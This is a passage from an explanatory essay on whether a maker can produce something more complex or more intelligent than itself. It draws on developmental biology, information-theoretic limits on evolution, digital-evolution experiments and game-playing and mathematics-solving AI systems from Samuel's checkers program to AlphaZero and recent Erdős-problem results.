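Von Neumann's machine needs a constructor to carry out its instruction, and DNA does nothing unless a cell reads it. A critic of the DNA counterexample can therefore object that a living cell in a womb, rather than the genome, builds the brain, and that the cell and the womb may be far more complex than the genome. Another critic might accept the genome as the maker but ask where its useful instructions came from. If they came from billions of years of evolution, then evolution is the brain's real maker, and the history of life on Earth doesn't look simple.

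### What the egg contributes

A human egg is about 0.12 millimetres across, which is very large for a cell. It contains the machinery that copies genes into RNA and makes proteins, the mitochondria that supply energy, and a large stock of RNA and proteins that the mother's body made. The embryo depends on this stock for two or three days, until most of its own genes become active.

In fruit flies, the egg also determines which end of the body will be the head. The mother's cells place RNA from a gene called *bicoid* at one end of the egg, and the head later develops there. If the mother has no working copy of the gene, her offspring grow without heads, even if they inherited a working copy from their father.

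So an egg can contain information that the embryo's own genes cannot replace, but that information came from the mother's genome. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) makes the same point about eggs in general. The previous generation's DNA directed the production of the egg's proteins and the packing of its chromosomes, which affects which genes a cell can use. A mother's genome differs from her child's only in small details, so most of what the egg contains is not a separate source of information.

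A cell can also pass on some structure that DNA doesn't specify. In 1965, Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn described cells of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that swims with rows of tiny hairs, in which some of the rows faced the wrong way. The cells' descendants had reversed rows for hundreds of generations, although their genes were ordinary. This happens because new hairs line up with the old ones beside them.

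Experiments that put a genome into a foreign cell give some idea of how much the cell matters. In 2005, researchers in China replaced the nuclei of goldfish eggs with nuclei from carp. The few fish that survived looked like carp but had about as many vertebrae as a goldfish, so the egg had evidently affected the body plan. In 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a laboratory-made copy of one bacterium's genome into a cell of a related species. After many divisions, the cell's descendants had the proteins of the species the genome came from. In both cases the genome determined most of the result, but it needed a cell similar enough to use it.

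Even if every protein molecule in the egg matters, the egg holds too little information to specify the brain's wiring connection by connection. Cells contain roughly 3 million protein molecules per cubic micrometre, so an egg has about 2.7 × 10¹² of them. Recording each molecule's type takes about 14 bits, and its position to the nearest 10 nanometres about 40 more. The whole list would fill about 18 terabytes, less than a tenth of the space needed to list a newborn's brain connections.

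That comparison also overstates the egg's complexity relative to the brain's. If we count every molecule in the egg, we should count every molecule in the brain too, and an adult's brain has more than a billion times the volume of an egg. Most of those positions can't matter, since proteins drift constantly. Suppose instead that we divide the egg into 1,000 regions and record the amount of each of 20,000 proteins in every region, using ten bits for each amount. That takes 25 megabytes. Nobody knows the true figure, but this seems more realistic than 18 terabytes. Adding the egg therefore doesn't make the builder as complex as a brain, as long as we describe both in the same amount of detail.

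### What the womb and the laws of physics contribute

*The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* (Vecchi and Santos, 2023) treats the uterus as part of a foetus's environment and divides what an environment supplies into materials and inputs. Materials are building blocks, such as amino acids. A growing brain needs a great many of them, but they do little to determine what gets built, because the same amino acids can become part of a mouse or a person.

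Inputs are conditions that affect development, such as temperature. In many turtles, the warmth of the nest determines whether an egg becomes a male or a female. This changes the whole body, but choosing between two sexes takes only one bit. A severe shortage of iodine during pregnancy can also have a large effect, permanently damaging a child's brain, but the iodine level is a single quantity that a few bits can describe.

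The development of birds weakens one possible defense of the complexity claim, that a child's maker is its mother, whose brain is as complex as the child's. On that view, nothing has produced anything more complex than itself. But a hen's egg can develop in an incubator that provides warmth, oxygen and an occasional turn, and the chick that hatches can soon walk and peck. Its brain has around 200 million neurons. Even if each neuron made only one synapse, listing the connections would take about 690 megabytes, more than twice the capacity of a chicken's genome. The hen made the egg, but nothing copied the connections in her brain into it as it formed, and her brain had no part in wiring the chick's after she laid it.

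Physical forces drive much of development. Proteins fold because of forces between their atoms, and the stickiness of cells and the tension in their membranes help to shape tissues. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the genome doesn't have to specify these processes, only supply constraints that push them in a particular direction. But physics is the same in a carp's egg and a goldfish's, so it can't explain why the eggs grow into different fish.

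### Are genes just one resource among many?

Supporters of *developmental systems theory* think dividing the credit this way is a mistake. Susan Oyama argued in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) that the information for an organism arises only during development, as genes, cells and surroundings interact. On this view, the genome has no special status among the many resources an organism inherits, which also include the egg, a suitable habitat and, in some species, a culture.

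The philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray supported this with an argument from Shannon's theory. We can treat any cause that varies as the source of a message, and everything we hold constant as the channel. If turtle eggs with the same genes develop at different temperatures, the turtles' sex carries information about temperature. If we instead keep the temperature the same and vary the genes, the turtles' bodies carry information about genes. Genes therefore have no special mathematical status as the source.

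This is right, but the same mathematics also lets us compare how much each source contributes. Temperature can put a turtle into one of two states, while the genome can vary at millions of positions that affect the animal, many of them independently. A brain needs oxygen as much as it needs DNA, but changing the oxygen supply produces healthy or damaged brains and never makes a mouse dig a different kind of burrow. Differences in the regions of the genome that affect burrowing in oldfield mice and deer mice do change the kind of burrow they dig.

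Vecchi and Santos defend a more moderate position, in which the genome, the developing organism and the environment are each a partial cause of what the organism can become. They argue that the organism and its surroundings change as it grows, and that these changes create possibilities that weren't there at the start. They therefore reject the idea that a genome contains every possible outcome in advance and the environment only selects one.

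The DNA counterexample is consistent with all of this, since it doesn't require the genome to contain the outcome or to work alone. But it is more accurate to say that a fertilised egg in a suitable environment builds the brain. A fair description of that egg still seems to be hundreds of thousands of times shorter than a list of the brain's wiring.

### Blueprint, program, recipe or generative model?

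Mitchell and Cheney compare the usual metaphors for what the genome does. They reject the blueprint because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular part of the brain. A blueprint also allows for little of the variation that appears even between genetically identical animals.

The biologist Ernst Mayr and the geneticists François Jacob and Jacques Monod introduced the idea of a genetic program in 1961. It fits the facts better than the idea of a blueprint, because a program describes steps instead of a result. But the orderly steps that embryologists observe in the embryo don't imply that the genome contains an orderly series of instructions. Cells use many genes at once, and the same gene does different jobs in different tissues.

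Mitchell and Cheney think Maynard Smith's recipe metaphor is closer, partly because the same recipe never produces exactly the same cake twice, but too loose to turn into a theory. They call the idea of the genome as a resource "decidedly vague" for a similar reason.

They propose that the genome encodes a *generative model*, a compressed representation from which a system can produce new examples of some type of thing. They take the idea from *autoencoders*, artificial neural networks with two halves. Suppose we train one on pictures of horses. The first half, the encoder, reduces each picture to a short list of numbers. The second half, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the picture from that list. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the network has to learn what horses have in common. In one type, the variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a range of likely values for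 each number instead of one exact value. The decoder can then turn new values, picked at random, into new pictures of horses.

In Mitchell and Cheney's analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the short list of numbers and development is the decoder. The analogy fits two facts that are hard to explain if the genome is a blueprint. Most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect on several traits, yet breeders can change one trait without disturbing the others much. Similarly, in some networks that generate faces, no single number in the list controls age or glasses, but a suitable combination of changes can make a face older without changing the glasses.

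Mitchell and Cheney also describe where the analogy fails. An embryo has to build its own decoder as it develops, because each new type of cell reads the genome differently. The variation between animals comes mostly from random events during growth, while in a variational autoencoder it comes from the list.

The analogy raises a further problem for anyone who uses it to defend the DNA counterexample. In an autoencoder, the short list only specifies which horse to draw. Most of the information about horses in general is in the decoder, which may have millions of weights. If the analogy were exact, the egg, not the genome, would contain most of what it takes to make a human being. Mitchell and Cheney have a good answer available, which is that DNA directs the production of nearly all of the cell's decoding machinery, in the mother or in the embryo itself. But then the genome has to supply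 both the list and most of the decoder. They suggest we could instead treat the genome and the egg together as the generative model.

### How selection puts information into a genome

Brain growth decompresses information already in the genome, so we still have to explain how that information got there. Rock pocket mice in the deserts of the American Southwest are a simple case. Most are sandy, like the ground they live on, but on patches of dark lava most are dark. In 2003, Michael Nachman and colleagues traced the difference in one of these populations to a single gene. Mutations arise regardless of the rock's colour, but owls and other predators catch more of the mice that stand out, so variants that match the rock become common. Someone who read that gene could then make a good guess about the rock's colour.

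*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes this as the creation of information. A cactus, for example, suggests a dry environment, and cacti are more likely to be found in one. It may be clearer to say that selection creates a *match* between genome and environment, since the fact about the environment already existed. Information theory allows this because information about the rock can reach the genome through the predators.

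Motoo Kimura, a Japanese geneticist, tried to measure how fast natural selection accumulates genetic information. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he defined this information by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of a gene in a population has a helpful mutation. Without selection, the chance that this version will eventually replace all the others is also one in 1,000. If selection makes that replacement certain, the population gains log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits.

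J. B. S. Haldane had already calculated how many deaths or lost births such a replacement requires, and found that the number hardly depends on how strong selection is. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains that the quantity Haldane calculated is exactly the information Kimura had defined. The number of deaths a species can withstand in each generation therefore limits how many bits it can gain. Kimura's figures come to about 0.29 bits a generation. He estimated that higher animals had gained around 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

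### Is there a speed limit?

A rough argument makes Kimura's low figure seem reasonable. If each couple has four children and two survive to breed, selection picks half of them, which is one bit of information. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a general version of this argument that he first published in 1995. He argues that if each couple has *n* children, the information expressed in the animals' bodies and behaviour can't grow faster than about log₂(*n* ÷ 2) bits a generation in the long run. Even with 16 children per couple, the limit would be only three bits a generation.

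The physicist David MacKay disputed this in 1999 with a simple model. A genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. If children differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains about one good bit a generation. If parents mix their genomes, it can gain around √*G* good bits a generation.

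Random genomes of *G* bits differ by about √*G* in their number of good bits (10,000 for a genome of 10⁸ bits), so keeping the better half raises the average by a fraction of that amount. Mixing then combines good bits from different parents, which restores much of the variation for the next round of selection.

Worden objects that fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if one of its enzymes fails. This matters less than he suggests; MacKay's model uses only the ranking of individuals, and ranking them by a product is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. Worden's stronger point is that a change can help in one genome and do harm in another. Mixing genomes can therefore break up combinations that work, and MacKay's model mostly leaves this out.

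Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure how far selection changes the likely outcomes of evolution:

*D* = Σ *ψ*(*u*) log₂(*ψ*(*u*) ÷ *φ*(*u*)),

where *φ*(*u*) is the probability of outcome *u* without selection and *ψ*(*u*) is its probability with selection. Suppose a position in the genome has two possible letters that would be equally likely by chance. If selection makes one of them certain, *D* is one bit. If selection only raises its probability to 75%, *D* is 0.19 bits.

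They show that the gain in each generation is at most

*k* × *N* × *C*,

where *N* is the size of the population and *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if there is only one parent. *C* measures how unequal individuals are in fitness. It is zero if everyone can expect the same number of offspring, and one bit if half the population produces all the offspring.

The earlier limits were roughly *C*, so the new one is higher by a factor of *N*. It is higher because each generation contains many births, and selection can slightly bias every one. A population can approach the limit only if selection on each position is weak. Strong selection mostly makes a variant spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result. Kimura's calculation ignored chance, which Hledík and colleagues say is why his limit was so strict.

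| | Assumptions | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Typical cost of replacing one variant with another | 0.29 |
| Worden | Four children per couple | at most 1 |
| MacKay | Mutation only | about 1 |
| MacKay | Parents mix genomes of 10⁸ bits | around 10,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues | Effective population of 10,000 with small differences in fitness | at most 600 |

At 600 bits a generation, a million generations could add 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 75 megabytes, which is about a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection must have been strong and changing environments must have undone some of the gains.

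These rates also suggest how much new information it took to turn an ape's brain into a human one. Two million years is about 80,000 generations. One bit a generation would allow 10 kilobytes, and 600 bits a generation would allow 6 megabytes. Worden concludes that nearly all the design information in a human brain is also in the brains of other mammals, which is probably right even at the higher figure.

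Peck and Waxman warn that we can't measure how much information selection has supplied by counting the positions it preserves. They use a standard model of a genome with 5 million positions, in its most extreme form, where the effect of every letter depends on all the others. Starting from a random sequence, a population gets stuck after about 17 helpful mutations, because every further change to a single letter does harm. Selection now preserves every position, so counting them would give 10 million bits, although nearly the whole sequence is still random.

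Real genes don't interact that strongly, but the warning applies to the 8.2% of the human genome that seems to matter. Its 63 megabytes are an upper limit on the information selection could have put there. Some of that DNA may record accidents that later mutations came to depend on. Hledík and colleagues add that weak selection on the rest of the genome could store some information that such counts miss.

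### Evolution inside a computer

Because biologists can't watch a brain evolve, they study evolution on a smaller scale in computer programs. The most widely used system is Avida. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes each Avida "organism" as a list of instructions, including those for copying itself. Copying sometimes introduces random errors, and the programs compete for memory and processor time. Most errors that have any effect are harmful, but a few help.

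Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Travis Collier used such programs in *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000). They defined the complexity of a genome as the information it stores about its environment, and estimated it from how much each position varies across the population. For DNA, a position scores

2 − *H* bits,

where *H* is the entropy of the letters found there. If every individual has the same letter, the position scores two bits. If all four letters are equally common, it scores nothing. Adami and colleagues argue that complexity has to increase in a fixed environment, because selection removes genomes that lose useful information and keeps those that gain it.

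This seems to conflict with Sayama's loops, which evolved to be smaller, but the environment may explain the difference. According to *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, digital genomes grew in environments with a lot of information and shrank in environments with little, where there was nothing new to record. Sayama's loops had little to respond to apart from space and one another.

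*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) suggests that the measure may instead show how consistent a population's genomes are. A successful mutation can temporarily make its genomes nearly identical, which would raise the score at positions that don't matter. *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* recommends avoiding this problem by waiting for variation to return before measuring. Waiting doesn't resolve Peck and Waxman's objection to counting positions, which also applies to this measure.

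In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex ability evolves, in this case a logical operation called EQU. According to *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, they aimed to test the role of selection for intermediate steps. EQU compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits match, so 0011 and 0101 give 1001. The ancestral program could copy itself but could not do any logic. The researchers gave extra processor time to programs that performed any of nine operations, with larger rewards for harder ones, and EQU was the hardest.

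The operation EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and it didn't evolve in any of them. The programs still mutated, competed and had as much to gain from EQU, but they earned nothing for simpler operations. With those rewards, selection could have preserved the simpler operations until further mutations combined them into EQU. No single simpler operation was essential, since EQU still evolved in some populations when the researchers withdrew the reward for any one of them.

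In another experiment, reported in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) found that a population evolved a way of counting its own steps, which they didn't reward directly and which was only indirectly useful. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, evolved simulated brains that had to get through a maze. The fitter a brain was, the greater the minimum complexity of its circuits. These brains are tiny, but they show selection increasing complexity because a task requires it.

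### Did the environment already contain the answer?

Critics of evolution can use Lenski's result too. EQU evolved only when the researchers rewarded the steps towards it, so perhaps the researchers supplied the information. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, developed this into a general argument in papers from 2009 and 2010. Both are prominent supporters of intelligent design.

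A blind guess at a password of 100 random bits has a chance of *p* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of being right. If someone who knows the password tells you after each guess how many bits are right, you can change one bit at a time and find it in about 100 more guesses, which raises the chance of success to *q* = 1. Dembski and Marks call log₂(*q* ÷ *p*) the *active information* of a search. Here it is 100 bits, and it came from the person who knew the password.

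Dembski and Marks then ask how hard it would be to find such a search by luck. Averaged over every possible search, the chance of success is *p*. At most a fraction *p* ÷ *q* of all searches can succeed with probability *q* or better, since otherwise the average would be higher than *p*. So finding a good search at random is at least as hard as finding the target at random. They call this the *conservation of information*.

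In the strongest form of the argument, mutation and selection can produce eyes and brains, but only where small improvements reliably lead towards them, and such environments are extremely rare among all conceivable ones. On this view, appealing to evolution replaces the question of where brains came from with the equally hard question of where this helpful environment came from. Dembski and Marks think the best answer is an intelligence.

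The mathematics is correct, but an average over all possible searches gives equal weight to every conceivable environment, and in nearly all of them a genome's fitness is unrelated to the fitness of similar genomes. In 2007, the mathematician Olle Häggström made this objection to an earlier version of Dembski's argument.

We don't live in an environment like that. About six of the new mutations in each child probably fall in DNA that matters. If similar genomes were no more alike in fitness than random ones, any one of those six would almost certainly be fatal. Yet most children are healthy, because a small change to a protein usually leaves it working in much the same way. This regularity comes from physics and chemistry, which also apply to things that never evolved.

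Dembski and Marks can still fairly ask why the laws of nature are so regular, which evolutionary theory doesn't explain. But their calculation greatly overstates how much information regularity requires. A rule such as "count the bits that match" takes only a few words to state, even though picking at random from all possible rules would almost never find it. A regular world may therefore need very little description, and if so, its regularity doesn't support the case for a maker as complex as a brain.

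The password itself is different, because a short rule can't supply 100 random bits. Dembski and Marks are right that a search needs a source for this kind of information. In nature the source is often easy to identify, and it can supply the information without any knowledge of the organisms. For example, a volcano left dark rock in the desert, and predators then removed the mice that didn't match it.

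### Is evolution a simple process?

The rules of evolution are simple. Things copy themselves with occasional errors, and some errors affect how many copies a thing leaves. Avida, a modest piece of software, carries out these rules and has produced abilities that nobody wrote into it.

But the rules can't produce a mouse or a human being without an environment, and Earth's environment takes a long description. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that organisms can't be more complex than the environment that selects them. If he is right, something like the complexity claim applies to adaptation, though not to details of an organism that are due to chance.

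The limit is less strict than it sounds, because much of an animal's environment consists of other living things. In the Avida study of coevolution, programs that had to keep escaping from parasites evolved more complex abilities than programs without parasites. The parasites also evolved, so hosts and parasites made each other's environments more complex. A simple starting environment can therefore become complex without outside help.

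Evolution is also far from simple if complexity means the amount of work it takes to produce something. Life has existed for at least 3.5 billion years, and roughly 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive now.

So evolution has simple rules and a complicated history. A defender of the complexity claim can count that whole history as the maker, including every ancestor, predator and volcano that affected our genes. That maker is more complex than a human brain, but it contains billions of brains, and most of its complexity has nothing to do with how ours work.

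## Can a maker build something more intelligent than itself?

Evolution refutes the claim that a maker cannot build something more intelligent than itself, if the claim covers makers of every kind. Natural selection has no goals, foresight, or understanding, yet it produced human beings. MacKenzie objected to Darwin's theory for this reason.

It is more useful to define *intelligence* as the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, than as the ability to produce clever results. By this definition a person is much more intelligent than a worm, and natural selection has no intelligence, because it can't take up a new problem and think about it. A defender of the claim that a maker can't build something more intelligent than itself could reply that natural selection is intelligent because it has produced organisms that fly, see in the dark and digest wood. But if clever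 results are enough to make a process intelligent, every maker is as intelligent as its products by definition, and the claim becomes as empty as Descartes's "higher form".

People who believe that God guided evolution can keep the claim, since the real maker would then be intelligent. Biology can't rule out such guidance. But theologians used the claim to argue that human minds must have an intelligent maker, and that argument is circular if they must assume such a maker to defend the claim.

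Parents are another counterexample. Many children grow up to be more intelligent than either parent. If none ever did, the highest level of intelligence in a species could never have risen.

Neither parents nor natural selection design anything, so a defender of the claim can restrict it to say that nobody can deliberately design something more intelligent than themselves. Dawkins limited the complexity claim in much the same way. The restricted claim also fits the intuition better. An engineer who designs a bridge has to work out where each beam goes, so it seems that an engineer who designed a mind would have to work out its thoughts. Machines are the obvious test of this claim because people design them deliberately.

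### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1830s, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer called the Analytical Engine, which he never completed. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950) tried to answer this objection, among others, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

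Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that the Engine could think for itself, but her lack of evidence didn't rule out a machine that could. The Engine was a general-purpose computer, so with enough speed and memory it could have run any program that a later computer can.

One stronger version of the objection is that machines never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from something a teacher had planted. Another version is that machines never surprise us. He replied that they surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated carelessly. Surprise is weak evidence of intelligence, since dice are surprising too. But Turing also pointed out that people who make the objection wrongly assume that someone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. For example, anyone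 can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without learning which opening is best.

Claude Shannon similarly wrote that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950). The designer could win by following the program's own method and looking further ahead, but he would need weeks for each move. So a designer can know exactly how a program chooses its moves and still lose to it. A defender of the restricted claim can fairly say that this machine is quicker than its designer rather than more intelligent.

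### Educating a child machine

Turing thought that a program able to pass for a person in a written conversation would need no more than about 10⁹ bits. He wrote about 1,000 bits of program a day, and calculated that 60 people at that rate would take 50 years to write it. He therefore looked for a quicker method.

Turing proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult's mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experiences. He thought the state at birth should be much easier to program than the adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The designer would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try a different one. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's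 judgement to natural selection. He had already taught a simple child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

The designer of a child machine doesn't have to know what the machine will learn, just as the genome doesn't contain the words a child will learn. But Turing probably underestimated how much mechanism a child machine would need. Innate skills such as burrowing show that animal brains start with much more structure than the notebook to which he compared a child's brain.

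Turing also described how a machine might give back more than it receives. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a pile of uranium. In a small pile, the neutron causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a pile above the critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are below their critical size and produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few are above it. He asked whether a machine could be above it too, but didn't claim to have proved that one could.

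### Ashby's chess player

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby addressed the restricted claim in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* If the designer plans every move, the machine can't play better than the plan. Ashby proposed letting a source of random events, such as radioactive decay, vary how the machine plays. Most of the variations will be useless, but a few may be better than anything the designer would have thought of. The machine keeps the ones that win, so its designer doesn't have to know how to win as long as they know what counts as winning.

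A random source will eventually produce every possible strategy, good or bad, so success depends on selecting the good ones. Ashby later argued that intelligence is largely the ability to pick the right option from many, and that machines could amplify this ability as engines amplify muscle power.

Ashby's argument shows that a machine could outplay its designer, but not that the method would be practical. Suppose a style of play depends on 16 settings with ten possible values each. There are 10¹⁶ combinations, and a machine that tried one every second would need more than 300 million years to try them all. If each setting can be improved separately, 160 trials are enough. Each trial still takes many games, because luck affects the result of any single game. It takes about 400 games to distinguish a player who wins 55% of the time from one who wins half, so 160 trials would take 64,000 games.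 Like the evolving programs in Avida, Ashby's machine needs small improvements that each bring some reward.

### The program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, found a faster way for a machine to improve at checkers. His program scored each position by adding up its features,

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each *f* measures one feature, such as control of the centre, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features but didn't know the right weights, or even whether some of the features were good or bad.

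The program scored a position directly, then looked several moves ahead and scored the positions that could follow. If the two scores differed, it adjusted the weights to bring the direct score closer to the one from looking ahead. It could therefore learn from individual moves instead of waiting for the game to end. In 1959, Samuel reported that it could learn in eight or ten hours to play better than the person who wrote it. This was not a very high standard, and in 1966 a later version lost all eight of its games against two of the world's best players.

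In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used checkers programs to argue that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He admitted that the programs used a rigid list of features and were clumsy at finishing a game, but people who had played against them reported originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted the features.

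Samuel disagreed, replying in *Science* four months later that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from occasional malfunctions, according to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them.

Samuel denied that his program originated anything, not that it could beat him. Whether he was right depends on what "put in" means. He put in the features and the method for adjusting the weights, but he couldn't have put in the weights that made the program strong, because he didn't know them. If "put in" covers everything that follows from his instructions, including what he didn't know, then his statement is true but doesn't limit how well a program can play.

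Samuel thought the only alternatives were to believe in magic or to believe that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Many scientists do believe the second. By his standard, they would have to say that nothing came out of Samuel either, except what his genes, teachers and experience had put in.

### Learning from the rules alone

Samuel's program relied on features that human players consider important. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, didn't use them. The researchers gave it the rules of a game, a neural network with random weights and a method of searching through possible moves. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero learned like this:

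1. Before each move, it explored hundreds of possible continuations, using the network's probabilities to decide where to look and its estimates to judge the results.
2. It used the search to choose a move, and played both sides in this way until the game ended.
3. It adjusted the network so that its probabilities came closer to the preferences of the search and its estimates came closer to the final result.
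4. It played more games with the improved network.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so training the network to imitate those moves improves it. The improved network then makes the next search better.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost six. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, was one of the world's strongest players of his age as a boy, but neither he nor any other human could have taught AlphaZero to play at that level.

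The makers still needed a lot of knowledge, since both the network and the search came out of decades of research. They also used thousands of specialised chips. Chess suits this method unusually well because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules make it clear who has won.

### Better than every player it learned from

Even a model that only imitates people can sometimes outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models on games from the website Lichess, using only players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given the board positions or the rules.

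The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 1500 can expect to score about 76% against one rated 1300 and about 95% against one rated 1000.

The result depends on how the model picks its moves. It gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls what happens next. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves as often as their probabilities suggest, so it makes mistakes about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator can't beat the best player in its data this way. If the players' average results in some position are *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ, the model's average result is

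(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ) ÷ *k*,

which is never higher than the best of them.

Near a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable move. This works like a vote among the players. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 20% choose each of three bad moves. A typical player would choose a bad move 60% of the time, but the model would nearly always play the best one.

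Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players fell for the same trap, the model would fall for it every time and do worse than the average player. This may explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in that model's training data were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

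The gain came mostly from a few important positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions. Weaker players often play sensibly until one serious blunder, and the vote removes many of those blunders.

Zhang and colleagues stress that removing mistakes is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised. The experiment refutes a simple form of the restricted claim, that a system trained to copy people can never outperform them. But the model is no better than a vote of all the players, so someone who counts all the players together as its maker can say it never surpassed its maker.

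### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test because they have no solution to copy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, picked ones he considered important and difficult. Nobody had solved any of them by August 2026. The AI systems had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

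Epoch AI, a research institute, gave five AI models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one statement with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought its total to five. Those five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, including the failed attempts.

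By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of papers that an unreleased model wrote and OpenAI released on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave this model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI claims to have completely solved 63% of those, or about 230 problems, and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

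These claims need some caution because only 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had independently confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Epoch AI's test, by contrast, may underestimate a system's mathematical ability, because the system may find a correct argument but run out of money before it can write the argument in Lean.

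Even the two solutions from the strict test show that people can build a system that solves problems nobody had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that mathematicians had given most of the 68 problems a lot of attention over several decades. The test doesn't show that humans couldn't have solved them. Astra's makers may never have tried, and a mathematician who spent another year on one of the problems might have succeeded.

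### Does a maker have to understand what it makes?

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no mind can fully explain a system as complex as itself. He thought of explaining as a kind of classifying. To explain a system in full detail, a mind must be able to represent all the relevant differences in how the system's parts could be arranged, and Hayek thought this requires a mind more complex than the system. He concluded that the human brain can never fully explain its own workings, but that we could understand the general principle by which it works without accounting for every detail.

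If a full explanation means a complete description, Hayek was wrong, because von Neumann's machine carries a description of its own components and programmers can write a program that prints its own text. His claim is stronger if a full explanation means being able to predict everything a system will do. If a computer could always predict its own answer to a yes-or-no question before answering, we could program it to give the opposite of the answer it predicted, and the prediction would be wrong. So no computer can always predict itself, though this doesn't prove that one mind could never predict another of equal complexity.

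Hayek's limit also applies to a single mind working without help. Engineers use notes and computers, and they divide the work. Probably no one can explain every part of an airliner, but a company can still build one.

More importantly, makers often don't need a full explanation. Samuel couldn't have said which weights his program should use, and AlphaZero's makers couldn't have explained in advance why a particular move was good. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Wiener thought the same, and this worried him. He wrote that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but may not do so until long after it has finished its task.

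Makers of learning machines need to understand the method of learning well enough to make it work, and they need a test that identifies better results. A defender of the restricted claim could use the need for a test to strengthen the argument, by saying that makers can't train a machine to produce an answer cleverer than any of their own if they can't recognise such an answer.

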